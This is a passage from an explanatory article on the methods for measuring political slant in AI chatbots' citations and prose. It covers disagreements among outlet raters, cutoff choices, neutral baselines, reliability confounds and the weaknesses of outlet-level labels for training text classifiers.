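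estimated slope = true slope × V / (V + E)

Here V is the variance of the outlets' true positions (how spread out they are) and E is the variance of the errors. If V is 4 and E is 1, the fraction is 0.8, so a chatbot that really gives an outlet five fewer citations for each point to the right would appear to give it only four fewer. If both variances were 4, the estimate would fall to 2.5. That estimate could be too small to tell from noise, and the researcher might wrongly report that the chatbot was even-handed.

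If two raters measure the same thing and make unrelated errors of the same size, the correlation between their ratings equals V / (V + E), where V is the variance of what they are measuring and E is the variance of each rater's errors. With a correlation of 0.8, regression slopes on either rater's scores would be a fifth too shallow, and dividing them by 0.8 would correct them.

That correction fails when the raters make some of the same mistakes. Suppose the true positions have a variance of 3, an error common to both raters has a variance of 1, and each rater's own errors have a variance of 1. The correlation is (3 + 1) / 5, which is again 0.8. But true positions now make up only three fifths of the variance in each rater's scores, so the slope of five would shrink to three. Dividing by 0.8 would raise it to 3.75, still well below five. The problem can't be detected from the two sets of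 scores alone, because shared errors raise the correlation between them just as true positions do.

Raters of American outlets could easily make the same errors. The panels at AllSides and the reviewers at Ad Fontes and Media Bias/Fact Check all know which outlet they are judging, so an outdated reputation could influence all of them. All three also define left and right mainly by current American politics. Lin and colleagues make the same point about reliability: combining several raters dilutes any one rater's quirks, but a bias they all share remains in the combined score. Detecting a shared bias takes a different kind of evidence, such as readings of the articles with the outlet's name hidden.

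### Twitter's feed, scored by two raters

*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Hardt and colleagues, 2021), an early study of political slant in an algorithm, used two raters side by side. When Twitter began ranking users' home feeds by predicted interest in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts on the old feed, which showed the newest posts first. The study compared those users with a random 4% who had the ranked feed. If a group of tweets had an amplification of 50%, users with the ranked feed were 50% more likely to see at least one of them.

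For politicians, the researchers could use party membership, which is public. In six of seven countries, including the United States, the ranked feed amplified the main party on the right more than the main party on the left. There was no significant difference in Germany.

News outlets have no party membership, so the team needed a reference for their slant. It first used only AllSides. After colleagues at Twitter questioned this, it also licensed Ad Fontes' ratings and published both sets of results. The data covered views in the United States from April 15 to August 15, 2020. About 101 million tweets linked to outlets AllSides had rated, and 89 million to outlets Ad Fontes had rated.

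With AllSides' labels, the ranked feed amplified partisan outlets more than centre ones, and the partisan right marginally more than the partisan left. With Ad Fontes' labels, amplification was distinctly low for the partisan left, at 10.5%. It differed little among the other groups, though it was lowest for neutral outlets. The feed therefore favoured the partisan right over the partisan left with both sets of labels, which is consistent with the results for politicians, but it favoured partisans on both sides over the centre only with AllSides' labels.

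The two raters put different outlets in the "left" group. Ad Fontes tended to rate left-leaning outlets as more neutral than AllSides did, while the two largely agreed about right-leaning outlets. For example, AllSides rated Vox and BuzzFeed Left, but Ad Fontes rated them only "skews left". Outlets with that pair of labels accounted for 16.2% of views, more than any other combination. Amplification varied widely among these outlets. The feed amplified Vox by 16% and slightly reduced BuzzFeed's reach. Moving a few large outlets between groups can therefore change a group's result even when the algorithm treats each outlet as before.

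### One hundred citations

The same thing can happen with a chatbot's sources. In this example, a chatbot's answers contain 100 links to seven real outlets. The number of links to each outlet is invented, but the ratings are real. The AllSides and Ad Fontes ratings are the August 2020 labels that Huszár and colleagues used. Where the raters treated opinion separately, the labels are for the outlet's news pages. The Media Bias/Fact Check scores come from *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026), which listed them in July 2026.

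On a common scale for all the raters, a left label counts as −2, lean left as −1, centre as 0, lean right as +1 and right as +2. Media Bias/Fact Check's "extreme" category also counts as −2 on the left and +2 on the right.

| Outlet | Links | AllSides (2020) | Ad Fontes (2020) | Media Bias/Fact Check label (2026) | Media Bias/Fact Check exact score (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press | 30 | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2.1 |
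| New York Times | 20 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −4.1 |
| Fox News | 20 | +1 | +1 | +2 | +8.0 |
| CNN | 10 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3.6 |
| NBC News | 10 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3.6 |
| Reason | 5 | +1 | 0 | +1 | +3.8 |
| One America News Network | 5 | +1 | +2 | +2 | +7.9 |

The mean is the sum of each outlet's rating times its number of links, divided by 100. With AllSides ratings, the three left-leaning outlets contribute −40 and the three right-leaning ones +30, so the mean is −0.10. The other common summary is the number of links to left-leaning outlets minus the number to right-leaning ones.

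| Reference | Mean | Links to the left | Links to the right | Left minus right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllSides, 2020 | −0.10 | 40 | 30 | +10 |
| Ad Fontes, 2020 | +0.10 | 20 | 25 | −5 |
| Media Bias/Fact Check, labels | −0.15 | 70 | 30 | +40 |
| Media Bias/Fact Check, exact scores divided by 5, sides cut at ±3.5 | 0.00 | 40 | 30 | +10 |

The chatbot leans slightly left by AllSides' labels and slightly right by Ad Fontes', on both summaries. The New York Times accounts for the whole difference in the mean, because AllSides labelled its news pages Lean Left and Ad Fontes put the paper in the neutral band. The raters also differ on Reason and One America News Network, but those differences cancel out. Across these seven outlets, the two raters' labels have a correlation of 0.78, almost the same as the 0.8 that Peterson found.

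Media Bias/Fact Check alone produces two different results, depending on whether its labels or its exact scores are used. Under the labels, the Associated Press, at −2.1, counts the same as the New York Times, at −4.1, which puts 70 links on the left. The exact scores reflect how far each outlet is from zero, so the 20 links to Fox News offset most of the links to left-leaning outlets, and the mean is almost exactly zero.

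Six years separate the first two sets of labels from the third, so some of the gap may reflect changes in the outlets or the rating methods. AllSides itself rated the Associated Press as centre in 2020 but as left by early 2026. Changing that one label in the example would take the AllSides mean from −0.10 to −0.70. The agency's narrow move to Lean Left in May 2026 would bring it back to −0.40.

The mean for the 100 links depends on only seven ratings, so if AllSides has misjudged the Associated Press, the same error enters the total 30 times. Suppose the typical error in a rating is half a point on the common scale and the errors are unrelated. The typical error in the chatbot's mean would then be about 0.22, so neither −0.10 nor +0.10 is good evidence of a lean. A researcher who treated the 100 links as independent would calculate a typical error of only 0.05.

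When a chatbot's sources are more lopsided, switching raters is less likely to change the direction of its measured lean. If 15 of the links to Fox News went to the New York Times instead, every set of ratings would put the chatbot on the left. But the size of the lean would vary twelvefold, from a mean of −0.05 with Ad Fontes to −0.36 with Media Bias/Fact Check's exact scores, −0.40 with AllSides' 2020 labels and −0.60 with Media Bias/Fact Check's labels.

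Audience-based scores use yet another zero point. In DomainDemo, the dataset of voters' Twitter links, CNN scores −0.132, or −0.26 when doubled to fit the common scale. That is about a quarter of the −1 that each of the three raters gives CNN.

A second invented chatbot gives 60 links to CNN, 20 to the Oklahoma City station's site news9.com (+0.297) and 20 to the Massachusetts site wickedlocal.com (−0.387). Its mean on the common scale is −0.19, with 80 links on the left and 20 on the right. If the centre is instead set at −0.16, which allows for Democrats sharing more sites overall, the mean becomes +0.13 and CNN's 60 links move from left to right, leaving 20 links on the left and 80 on the right.

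### Three outlets a tenth of a point past the line

Sorting outlets into left, centre and right requires cut-offs, and a small difference in where they fall can matter a great deal. A recent example is the study by Xia and colleagues, which tested the tools that summarise news articles on request in three web browsers: Google Chrome (which uses Gemini), Microsoft Edge (which uses Copilot) and Perplexity's Comet.

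The researchers sampled 1,000 political articles published between January 2024 and June 2025 from each of 15 American outlets. In February and March 2026, an automated system opened each article in three browsers and asked for a summary. All three browsers produced usable summaries for 13,777 articles, giving 41,331 summaries in total.

Xia and colleagues divided Media Bias/Fact Check's scale at −3.5 and +3.5 to get five outlets in each political group. CNN, NBC News and The Guardian all score −3.6, so three of the five outlets on the left are only a tenth of a point past the cutoff. Media Bias/Fact Check's own centre band ends at ±1.9, which would move the Associated Press (−2.1) from the centre to the left and CBS News (+2.2) from the centre to the right.

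Xia and colleagues found that the browsers were about equally accurate for all three groups. A language model, GPT-5.5, checked each sentence of a summary against the original article, and on average the article supported 82.8% of the sentences. The researchers also published the accuracy for each outlet, so the groups can be redrawn with other cut-offs. The figures below are simple averages across outlets and browsers, with the number of outlets in brackets.

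| Cut-off | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ±1.9, the edge of Least Biased | 82.7% (6) | 83.9% (3) | 82.4% (6) |
| ±3.5, as in the study | 82.9% (5) | 82.9% (5) | 82.7% (5) |
| ±3.7 | 84.8% (2) | 82.4% (8) | 82.7% (5) |
| ±5, where Media Bias/Fact Check's Left and Right begin | 85.8% (1) | 83.1% (12) | 79.4% (2) |

At a cutoff of ±3.5, the left and right groups have almost identical accuracy. Raising the cutoff by 0.2 leaves only MSNBC and the New York Times on the left, and the left group comes out about two points ahead. At ±5, with one outlet on the left and two on the right, the left group leads by more than six points, which could be read as evidence that AI browsers garble conservative news. But accuracy for single outlets ranges from 79.0% for Fox News to 87.0% for Reason, both on the right, so a comparison of such small groups is weak evidence of political slant. The study's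 finding of no difference is more believable, because it uses more outlets on each side and also roughly holds at ±1.9.

The choice of outlets also matters. Xia and colleagues considered including Breitbart and ZeroHedge but dropped them because the browsers consistently declined to summarise their pages. The accuracy figures for the right therefore cover only outlets whose pages the browsers would summarise.

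The study's main result on political bias depends much less on the outlet ratings, because another model, GPT-5.2, scored each article and summary individually, from far left to far right. Summaries were less slanted than the original for 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones. Of the neutral articles, 94.7% got neutral summaries. Regrouping the outlets would not change these figures.

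The overall averages don't show how the browsers differed. Edge toned down 53% of right-leaning articles but only 34% of left-leaning ones, while Chrome and Comet treated the two sides about equally. All three browsers neutralised praise of Republicans more often than criticism of them (41.2% versus 22.6% on average). Xia and colleagues read a small sample of the articles and concluded that at least part of this imbalance came from the originals. Criticism was often the whole point of an article, which made it hard to leave out of a summary, whereas praise tended to be in the framing. They also found signs that Edge handled pro-Republican articles differently, introducing 6.6% of its summaries of them as "neutral", compared with 1.9% for pro-Democratic articles.

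The researchers had GPT-5.2 score the articles directly, which avoided the problem of outlet cut-offs but made the model's scores the reference. They checked it against a human annotator on 25 articles and their 75 summaries, and the two gave the same score on the five-point scale 80% of the time. Most disagreements were between neighbouring points, such as centre and left of centre, but the choice between those two points decides whether an article counts as slanted.

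## Do the outlets an AI cites reveal its slant?

During the 2026 Senate race in Maine, Fox News examined what chatbots told users about Platner, the presumptive Democratic nominee. Gemini listed four favourable developments, then mentioned scrutiny of his personal background. It cited a CNN video about his appeal and left out a critical report by Fox News Digital. Fox News treated this as an example of chatbots passing on left-wing media bias.

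Researchers draw similar conclusions from much larger samples. They collect a chatbot's links, look up each outlet's political lean, and compare the totals for left and right. The totals are often lopsided, but which outlets a chatbot links to also depends on the question, the search engine and what publishers have put online.

### What the counts show

In *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, Yang (2025) used conversations from a website where people put a question to two AI search systems and choose the better answer. Between March and May 2025, answers from 12 OpenAI, Google and Perplexity models contained 366,087 citations, of which 32,865 (9%) went to news outlets. Yang scored these outlets with DomainDemo, a dataset of links that American voters shared on Twitter, and counted those below −0.33 as left-leaning and those above +0.33 as right-leaning.

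| Provider | Left | Centre | Right | High-quality outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 85.2% | 0.3% | 96.2% |
| Google | 26.3% | 72.8% | 0.8% | 92.2% |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 75.2% | 1.2% | 89.7% |

(Yang's text gives the centre figures for Google and Perplexity the other way round, but the shares only add up to about 100% in this order.)

Left-leaning outlets received roughly 20 to 50 times as many citations as right-leaning ones. Yang calls this a pronounced liberal bias and notes that left and centre outlets together received over 98% of citations. The left-to-right ratio is better evidence of bias than this combined share. The combined share is poor evidence because centre outlets received most of the citations, so centre and right-leaning outlets together also received a large share, 74% to 86%.

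The centre band is wide enough to include the New York Times, CNN and The Guardian. It extends to −0.33, so a site can count as centre even if Republicans were about half as likely as Democrats to have shared it. A narrower band would move many citations from centre to left.

But many of the "left-leaning" sites are not American. Among the 20 outlets that OpenAI's models cited most, the left-leaning ones were El País, The Atlantic, Le Monde, the Russian business site RBC and Know Your Meme, which documents internet jokes. For Google's models, they were Al Jazeera, the Chinese portal Sina, PBS and The Hindu. DomainDemo shows which American voters shared Le Monde, which is weak evidence of its place in French politics. Most of the questions also weren't political, and many were about technology, sport or entertainment.

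Proma, Pate and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of LLMs for Countering Misinformation*, fixed the choice of outlets in advance. They gave GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku 12 political statements and said which were true. The models had to support or rebut each statement with headlines from ten outlets:

- left: the New York Times, CNN, the Washington Post and MSNBC
- centre: AP, The Economist and the BBC
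- right: Fox News, the New York Post and the Washington Examiner

Each model produced 1,920 answers, 160 for each statement. GPT-4o mini and Claude mostly named the Washington Post, the New York Times and CNN, and rarely named the outlets on the right. Gemini named none of the ten outlets in 99.4% of its answers, so they provide almost no evidence of its preferences.

Most of the headlines were probably invented. The researchers searched a news database and found nothing similar for 3,990 of GPT-4o mini's 4,096 headlines or for 1,795 of Claude's 1,805. The experiment therefore shows which outlets these models associate with a credible rebuttal. That may be a more direct sign of a model's leanings than links from a live search, but it can't show what a chatbot with web access would read and cite.

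The choice of statements could also have affected the result. Eight of the 12 were false, including a claim that 20 to 30 million people were in the United States illegally. If more of the false claims were popular on the right than on the left, left-leaning outlets would have been more obvious places to find rebuttals.

Citation counts don't always lean left. In *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026) tested an Icelandic public information service before the August 2026 referendum on resuming talks to join the European Union. The service used Google's Gemini models, which searched the web to answer 287 questions.

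The researchers matched 153 of the resulting references to outlets covered by a national survey of media audiences. They measured each outlet's skew as the share of its audience on the right minus the share on the left. The cited outlets averaged +0.17, compared with about zero for the population. The service never cited RÚV, Iceland's public broadcaster and most widely used news source.

Einarsson and colleagues also placed the outlets on a scale from nationalist to internationalist, which matters more in a vote about the European Union. On that scale, the average cited outlet matched the population, so the same links leaned to one side on one political question but not on another.

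### What determines which links appear

The rightward lean disappeared in another run by the Icelandic team, a few days apart, that used the same questions, model and search tool. The instructions were nearly identical, except that the model had to return its citations in a structured list instead of writing them into the answer. The average skew in this run was −0.01, and RÚV received 50 citations.

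The team ran this version with and without a list of trusted websites in the instructions. The list raised the share of citations to those sites from 12% to 21% but did not change the average skew. A stable preference for right-leaning outlets should have appeared in every run. Einarsson and colleagues conclude that source choice depends on the whole configuration, so a result from one configuration may not apply to another that uses the same model.

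The outlets an AI cites also depend on the question. Gardner (2026), in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information*, describes a study of 151,872 answers from seven AI products about 63 close races in the US midterms. When questions repeated attacks on Democratic candidates, the share of citations going to reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18% to 4%, while local news rose to 31% and partisan outlets rose to 8.3%. The study attributes the shift to the questions, not to differences between the products. It didn't include matching attacks on Republicans, so it can't show whether the products would treat critics of the two parties alike.

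AI models cite different sources even when asked the same question. For *Inside AI's election news diet*, Miyazaki and Thompson (2026) asked five models about each of the 35 US Senate races every day from October 17 to November 3, 2026, and collected more than 15,750 answers. Most pairs of models shared fewer than 10% of their sources. The most-cited news outlet was AP for GPT, Yahoo for Claude, PBS for Gemini and the New York Times for Grok.

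Some of these differences began with the search terms. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for candidates' positions in only 6%, while GPT and Gemini searched mostly for positions. A search for polls is likely to find news stories, and a search for positions is likely to find campaign websites, so the models could cite different links even if they had no preference between outlets.

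Commercial agreements may also affect which outlets an AI cites, perhaps by making them easier to find or quote. OpenAI has signed content deals with AP, the Financial Times, Axios, Time and The Atlantic, which together received 31.3% of its models' news citations in Yang's data. But a deal doesn't guarantee citations. OpenAI also has one with News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal and the New York Post, and neither paper was among the 20 outlets its models cited most. Yang acknowledges that the data can't separate the model's effects from the search system's.

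A chatbot that relies on a search engine can pick up that engine's political slant. According to Yang's review of earlier work, AllSides and academic researchers found that Google tended to show more left-leaning sources in its search results and top stories, whatever the user's politics.

One way to allow for this is to use a search product as the baseline. Yang describes a 2025 study by Jaidka and Furniturewala, who sent more than 80,000 queries covering 11 countries to Google News and to an AI search tool that combined GPT-4o with a news database. The AI tool leaned left slightly less than Google News did. The same tool could therefore be rated left-leaning relative to a political midpoint but slightly right-leaning relative to Google News.

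### Sites made to be cited

Some political groups run websites that look like local newspapers. The credibility-rating company NewsGuard tested seven chatbots on election questions involving 12 of these sites, six on each side. Its analysts published the results in Politico Magazine in September 2026. Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site. The rate was highest for ChatGPT (70.8%) and lowest for Grok (29.2%). Only one answer identified a site it cited as partisan.

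In NewsGuard's test, left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of chatbot answers and right-leaning sites in 11.9%. This three-to-one ratio may reflect publishing volume rather than political slant. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period. If they had published three times as many relevant articles, a chatbot choosing at random among relevant articles from both sides would have produced about the same ratio. NewsGuard also designed the questions around these sites, so the combined 48.2% is not an estimate of how often they appear in everyday answers.

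NPR's Huo (2026), in *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates*, reported on October 30, 2026 that ChatGPT was picking up imitation local news sites that promoted Democrats in House races, while Google's products avoided promoting the sites. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) reports that 19 of ChatGPT's responses, about half of those NPR collected, cited these sites. One of them, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same Democrat.

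The Washington Post found that ChatGPT cited the Ballot Brief, an election site built with AI, in 22% of its election answers, and Microsoft's Copilot cited it in 75%. Werdmuller (2026), in *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude*, says one man on the right controls the site. Claude relied on established nonprofit voter guides in the Post's first round of tests but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the second.

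These results are better evidence that chatbots are easy to influence than that they favour a party. A site can appear in many answers because it has a page on an election that few journalists have covered.

### Citing an outlet without agreeing with it

A chatbot may link to a Fox News story to explain why the story is wrong, but in a citation count this is still a link to a right-leaning outlet. If the chatbot quotes a New York Times report on a Republican's speech, that counts as a link to a left-leaning outlet, even if the answer consists mostly of the Republican's own arguments.

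A chatbot can cite a propaganda outlet and still tell the reader that the outlet's claim is false. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard found that AI answers and search engines referred people to state-controlled or state-aligned media at largely similar rates, but the chatbots failed less often. A chatbot failed if, for example, it repeated a false story as true or didn't challenge a false premise. A search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information. Because these tests differ, the failure rates are only roughly comparable.

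Truth Search showed a similar gap in Brookings' tests, citing only conservative sources but giving liberal answers to quizzes. Grok may show the reverse, since it moved to the right on the Political Compass Test in 2025 but cited the New York Times more than any other news outlet in Miyazaki and Thompson's 2026 study. The two studies probably tested different versions of Grok, so this is weak evidence at best.

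Researchers can avoid the problem by judging an answer separately from the sources it links to. Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench*, which reports expert judgements of 12,542 chatbot answers, lists a clear partisan lean and a citation to a foreign state-controlled outlet as separate faults.

### Links that no one has rated

Ratings of news outlets cover only a small part of what chatbots cite. In Yang's data, 91% of citations were to pages that weren't from news outlets. In the Icelandic study, the reviewed web-search answers contained an average of 5.8 sources, which implies that the 153 references in the political analysis were about a tenth of the total.

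News makes up a larger share of citations in answers about elections, but still far from all of them. In the study that Gardner describes, 17% of citations were to local and regional outlets and 10.8% were to national outlets. In *AI and Elections*, States United found that Wikipedia alone accounted for 12.3% of 3,481 links.

Some unrated pages are openly political, such as candidates' campaign websites. In Miyazaki and Thompson's study, these sites made up almost a fifth of GPT's citations, while Claude hardly cited them. An analysis restricted to news outlets would not detect that a chatbot cited one party's campaign websites far more often than the other's. Such an imbalance would be easy to check for, since each candidate's party is public.

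Ratings can also miss new websites. The Alaska Independent, a partisan site aimed at the state's 2026 Senate race, registered its web address on May 30, 2026. DomainDemo's data end in April 2022, so it has no score for the site. Researchers who drop unrated links may lose the most partisan ones, and counting those links as neutral will make the chatbot look more balanced than it is.

### What would a neutral share be?

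Even if every link had a correct rating, a researcher would still need to decide how many links to each side a neutral chatbot would provide. There are at least four reasonable answers.

**Equal numbers of links to left and right** give both sides the same exposure, but to meet this standard a chatbot may have to ignore how much each side has published on the subject. The comparison is tempting because NewsGuard used equal numbers of sites from each side.

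Researchers can use **shares of readership** to compare the outlets a chatbot cites with those people already choose to read. This is close to the Icelandic team's approach, and by this standard the absence of RÚV looks odd. The method also favors popular outlets, and the result depends on whose readers the researcher counts.

Comparing a chatbot's citations with outlets' **shares of relevant articles** comes closest to isolating the chatbot's own choices, because it accounts for what the chatbot could have found. But a political group could change this baseline by publishing thousands of articles, and the chatbot would then have to cite more of the group's articles to seem neutral.

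**Shares of reliable reporting** suit a tool that people use to find facts. This baseline depends on reliability ratings, which have their own critics.

The choice can reverse a result. Suppose a chatbot's answers about a tax bill contain 100 links to news outlets: 45 to the left, 35 to the centre and 20 to the right. Of the articles on the bill from left-leaning and right-leaning outlets, 80% came from the left. Let L and R be the numbers of links to the left and right, and let b be the left's neutral share of those links. The chatbot's excess of links to the left is

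excess = L − b × (L + R)

| Neutral share | b | Expected links to the left | Actual links to the left | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of links | 0.5 | 32.5 | 45 | +12.5 |
| Share of relevant articles | 0.8 | 52 | 45 | −7 |

The chatbot leans left by the first standard and right by the second. If each link were an independent choice, both results would be statistically significant at the 5% level. Collecting more links would make both results more precise but wouldn't resolve the conflict. The left's share of this chatbot's partisan links is 45/65, or about 69%, so the chatbot leans left under any baseline that gives the left a smaller share and right under any baseline that gives it a larger one.

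Published studies often don't state this choice. Yang's description of a liberal bias makes most sense if a neutral system would cite left-leaning and right-leaning outlets about equally. Proma and colleagues tested whether their models used the ten listed outlets equally often. Since four were on the left and three on the right, a model that did so would still have cited left-leaning outlets more than right-leaning ones.

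### Reliability or politics?

A system that mostly cites reliable outlets may cite few right-leaning ones for that reason alone. If a chatbot chose at random among the outlets Ad Fontes Media counts as reliable, 88% of its links would go to outlets in the middle, 11% to outlets on the left and 1% to outlets on the right.

Those figures are fairly close to the 85.2%, 14.5% and 0.3% that Yang found for OpenAI's models. The comparison is rough, because the centre is defined differently in each set and real chatbots cite some outlets far more than others. Still, it shows that a ratio of more than ten to one can arise without any political preference in the choice of links.

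Peterson tried to separate the two explanations in an experiment on praise. In each prompt, a user told a model about a plan involving a news outlet, such as promoting it on social media. Each outlet had 16 prompts, half with plans to support the outlet and half with plans to oppose it. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored each reply as praise (+1), neutral (0) or criticism (−1) of the plan, and Peterson reversed the scores for the opposing prompts. The six models tested, chosen in June 2024, were GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude 3 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen 1.5 32B.

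The models praised right-leaning outlets less, so they initially seemed to favour the left. But the most politically extreme outlets also tended to have low reliability ratings, and slightly more of those outlets were on the right. Peterson therefore used a regression to estimate the effect of an outlet's lean while holding its reliability constant. The lean and reliability ratings both came from Ad Fontes' 2019 data.

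When the analysis controlled for reliability, an outlet's political lean had no significant effect on how much praise it received from GPT-3.5 Turbo, Claude or Mixtral. Qwen, Llama and Gemini still gave less praise to outlets further to the right. Moving an outlet ten points to the right had about the same effect as lowering its reliability by eight points in Qwen, seven in Llama and three in Gemini. More reliable outlets received more praise from every model except Mixtral, where the effect was too small to distinguish from zero.

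Peterson then repeated the analysis with AllSides' ratings of lean. The effect disappeared in Gemini but remained in Llama and Qwen. In Llama it was now larger than the effect of reliability. The evidence of a preference for left-leaning outlets is therefore fairly solid for Llama and Qwen, but for Gemini it depends on whose ratings are used.

This check has limits. Peterson found no public alternative to Ad Fontes' reliability scores, so both analyses relied on them. The Ad Fontes data also placed Newsmax and the Daily Signal, two conservative outlets, left of centre. Mistakes like these tend to hide a real effect of lean, which might help explain why Llama's effect was stronger with AllSides' ratings. The experiment also measured praise rather than citations, and a model could praise someone for promoting Reuters but still cite whatever its search engine returned first.

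Attributing a political difference to reliability also assumes that the reliability ratings are fair. The Media Research Center says Ad Fontes' ratings favour the left. If it were right, holding reliability constant would remove part of the slant that researchers were trying to measure.

Even if the ratings were perfectly fair, a preference for reliable outlets could tilt what readers see. Someone who relied on the chatbot that chose at random from Ad Fontes' reliable outlets would see about 11 left-leaning sources for every right-leaning one. That person might miss the right's best arguments and accurate stories that only right-leaning outlets covered. Users may not notice the tilt. In 1,534 comparisons between AI search answers, Yang found no significant link between the cited outlets' politics and which answer people preferred.

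A chatbot may cite one side's outlets more often because they are more reliable, but its links are still politically unbalanced. Adding unreliable outlets to even up the numbers would make its answers less accurate. A more useful test would compare outlets with similar reliability ratings that covered the same event, and check whether the chatbot still chose those on one side more often.

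## Can an outlet's rating be passed on to a single text?

A chatbot's links show where it sends people, but most of what they read is the chatbot's own prose, which has no publisher and so no outlet rating. To score that prose, many researchers use a classifier, a program that takes in a text and returns a label such as left, centre or right. Training one takes thousands of labelled examples. Few research teams can pay people to read that many articles, so they borrow labels from the outlets:

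1. A rating organisation places each outlet on the left, in the centre or on the right.
2. Researchers collect articles from those outlets and give each article its outlet's rating. This is a source-level label.
3. They train a classifier to predict the labels from the words of the articles.
4. They run the classifier on text that an AI system has written.

The second step, applying an outlet's rating to each of its texts, is the weak one. If a rater places Fox News on the right, a Fox report of a bridge collapse is labeled right-wing, even if the Associated Press would have published the same words.

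It is common to label an article with its outlet's rating. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (Volf and Simko, 2025) uses 12 public datasets of American political texts. Seven consist of news articles with labels from AllSides, and in five of those seven, each article has its outlet's label. Volf and Simko took one of the five and ran a program on it that detects whether a text is about politics. The program classed about two thirds of the articles as non-political, and when Volf and Simko read examples, they found that most were. Without the filter they then applied, a classifier would have learned to attach political labels to texts with no politics in them.

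### How often do articles differ from their outlets?

For *We Can Detect Your Bias*, Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020) downloaded 34,737 articles by 73 outlets from AllSides, which shows coverage of the same story from the left, centre and right. An article's label differed from its outlet's in only 1,080 cases, or 3.11%. Volf and Simko call this level of error acceptable, and so accept some labels inherited from outlets.

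The figure is good evidence only if someone judged the articles separately from their outlets. Baly and colleagues say AllSides labelled each article manually, through blind surveys, editorial reviews, independent reviews and community feedback. But AllSides uses those methods to rate whole outlets from samples of their work, so those methods are unlikely to have produced 34,737 separate judgements.

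More likely, AllSides gave most articles their outlet's rating and made some exceptions. A sample page that Baly and colleagues reproduce suggests that columnists were one kind of exception. It lists a column by Marc Thiessen calling for an end to the coronavirus lockdown under his own name and on the right, although he writes for the Washington Post, which raters usually place left of centre. If most labels did come from the outlets, 3.11% is the rate at which AllSides made exceptions, and it is a poor guide to how often readers who didn't know the outlet would disagree with the label.

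A 2019 competition to detect extremely partisan news provides more direct evidence. According to Baly and colleagues, its organisers supplied 754,000 articles that carried their outlet's label and 1,273 labelled by hand, some of which they kept for testing. All the top systems did best when they trained only on the hand-labelled articles, although the other set was about 600 times as large.

### Learning the outlet instead of the politics

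A classifier can predict an outlet's label without detecting any political slant in the text. It only has to identify the outlet, perhaps from its house style or usual topics, and apply the label it learned for that outlet in training.

Baly and colleagues tested for this with 1,200 articles, 100 from each of 12 outlets. They trained one set of classifiers on data that included other articles from those outlets, and another set on data that excluded the outlets. Some classifiers used BERT, an early language model from Google, and the others used an LSTM, an older kind of neural network.

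| | Test outlets included in training | Test outlets absent from training |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 79.8% correct | 36.8% correct |
| LSTM | 66.2% correct | 32.3% correct |
| Always choosing the most common label | 41.7% correct | 41.7% correct |

On unfamiliar outlets, both classifiers did worse than a program that gave every article the same label.

The team also trained BERT to identify which of 73 outlets had published each article. It was right 80% of the time, even though the team had removed the names of outlets and authors from the text. A program that can do this doesn't need to understand politics to get most source-level labels right.

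In another experiment, Baly and colleagues predicted the labels using only the Twitter bios of each outlet's followers, and got 62.7% right. Adding BERT's analysis of the article raised this to just 63.1%.

The researchers partly fixed the problem by training on groups of three articles about the same topic. Two had the same label but came from different outlets, and the third shared an outlet with one of them but had a different label. The classifier learned to treat the two with the same label as more alike, so recognising the outlet no longer helped. Accuracy on unfamiliar outlets rose to 51.4% with BERT, and to 72.0% with the biographies of the outlets' Twitter followers added. But every group needs at least one article whose label differs from its outlet's, so the method relies heavily on AllSides' 1,080 exceptions. Follower biographies also aren't available for a chatbot's answer, so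 51.4% is the more relevant figure for AI-written text.

These results are from 2020, and language models have improved enormously since then, but more powerful models don't necessarily solve this problem. Baly and colleagues cite earlier work on propaganda detection in which error rates rose on unfamiliar sources, and rose more for more powerful programs. Volf and Simko found that existing classifiers generally do poorly on kinds of text they were not trained on. AI-written text is one of those kinds for any classifier trained only on newspapers.

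### Scoring news that AI has written

Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, used classifiers of this kind on AI-written news. They started with 2,100 human-written articles, 300 in each of seven categories, including politics, guns, religion and sport. They gave the journalists' summaries of these articles to nine language models and told each model to write three articles from each summary, one with no slant specified, one left-wing and one right-wing. This produced 56,700 articles. The models, all since replaced, included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2.

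The researchers trained two classifiers on Baly's AllSides data and a set of German news articles that they had translated into English. On test articles, one classifier erred towards the left and the other towards the right, so they averaged the two. For each article, they calculated

score = P(right) − P(left)

where each P is the probability that the classifiers gave to that label. They then compared each AI article with the human one on the same subject:

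shift = score of AI article − score of human article

Suppose the classifiers give a journalist's article a 30% chance of being right-wing and a 40% chance of being left-wing. Its score is −0.10. If the AI version gets 20% and 50%, its score is −0.30 and the shift is −0.20, towards the left.

On average, the models' articles shifted left. The shift was largest for GPT-4, followed by GPT-3.5 and Llama 2-Chat. Models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions shifted only slightly. When prompted to write right-wing news, most models produced articles that the classifiers placed near the centre.

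Measuring a shift is better than scoring AI text alone. If the classifiers place every text 0.2 too far to the left, subtracting one article's score from the other's removes the error. Errors caused by the topic should mostly disappear too, because both articles are about the same subject.

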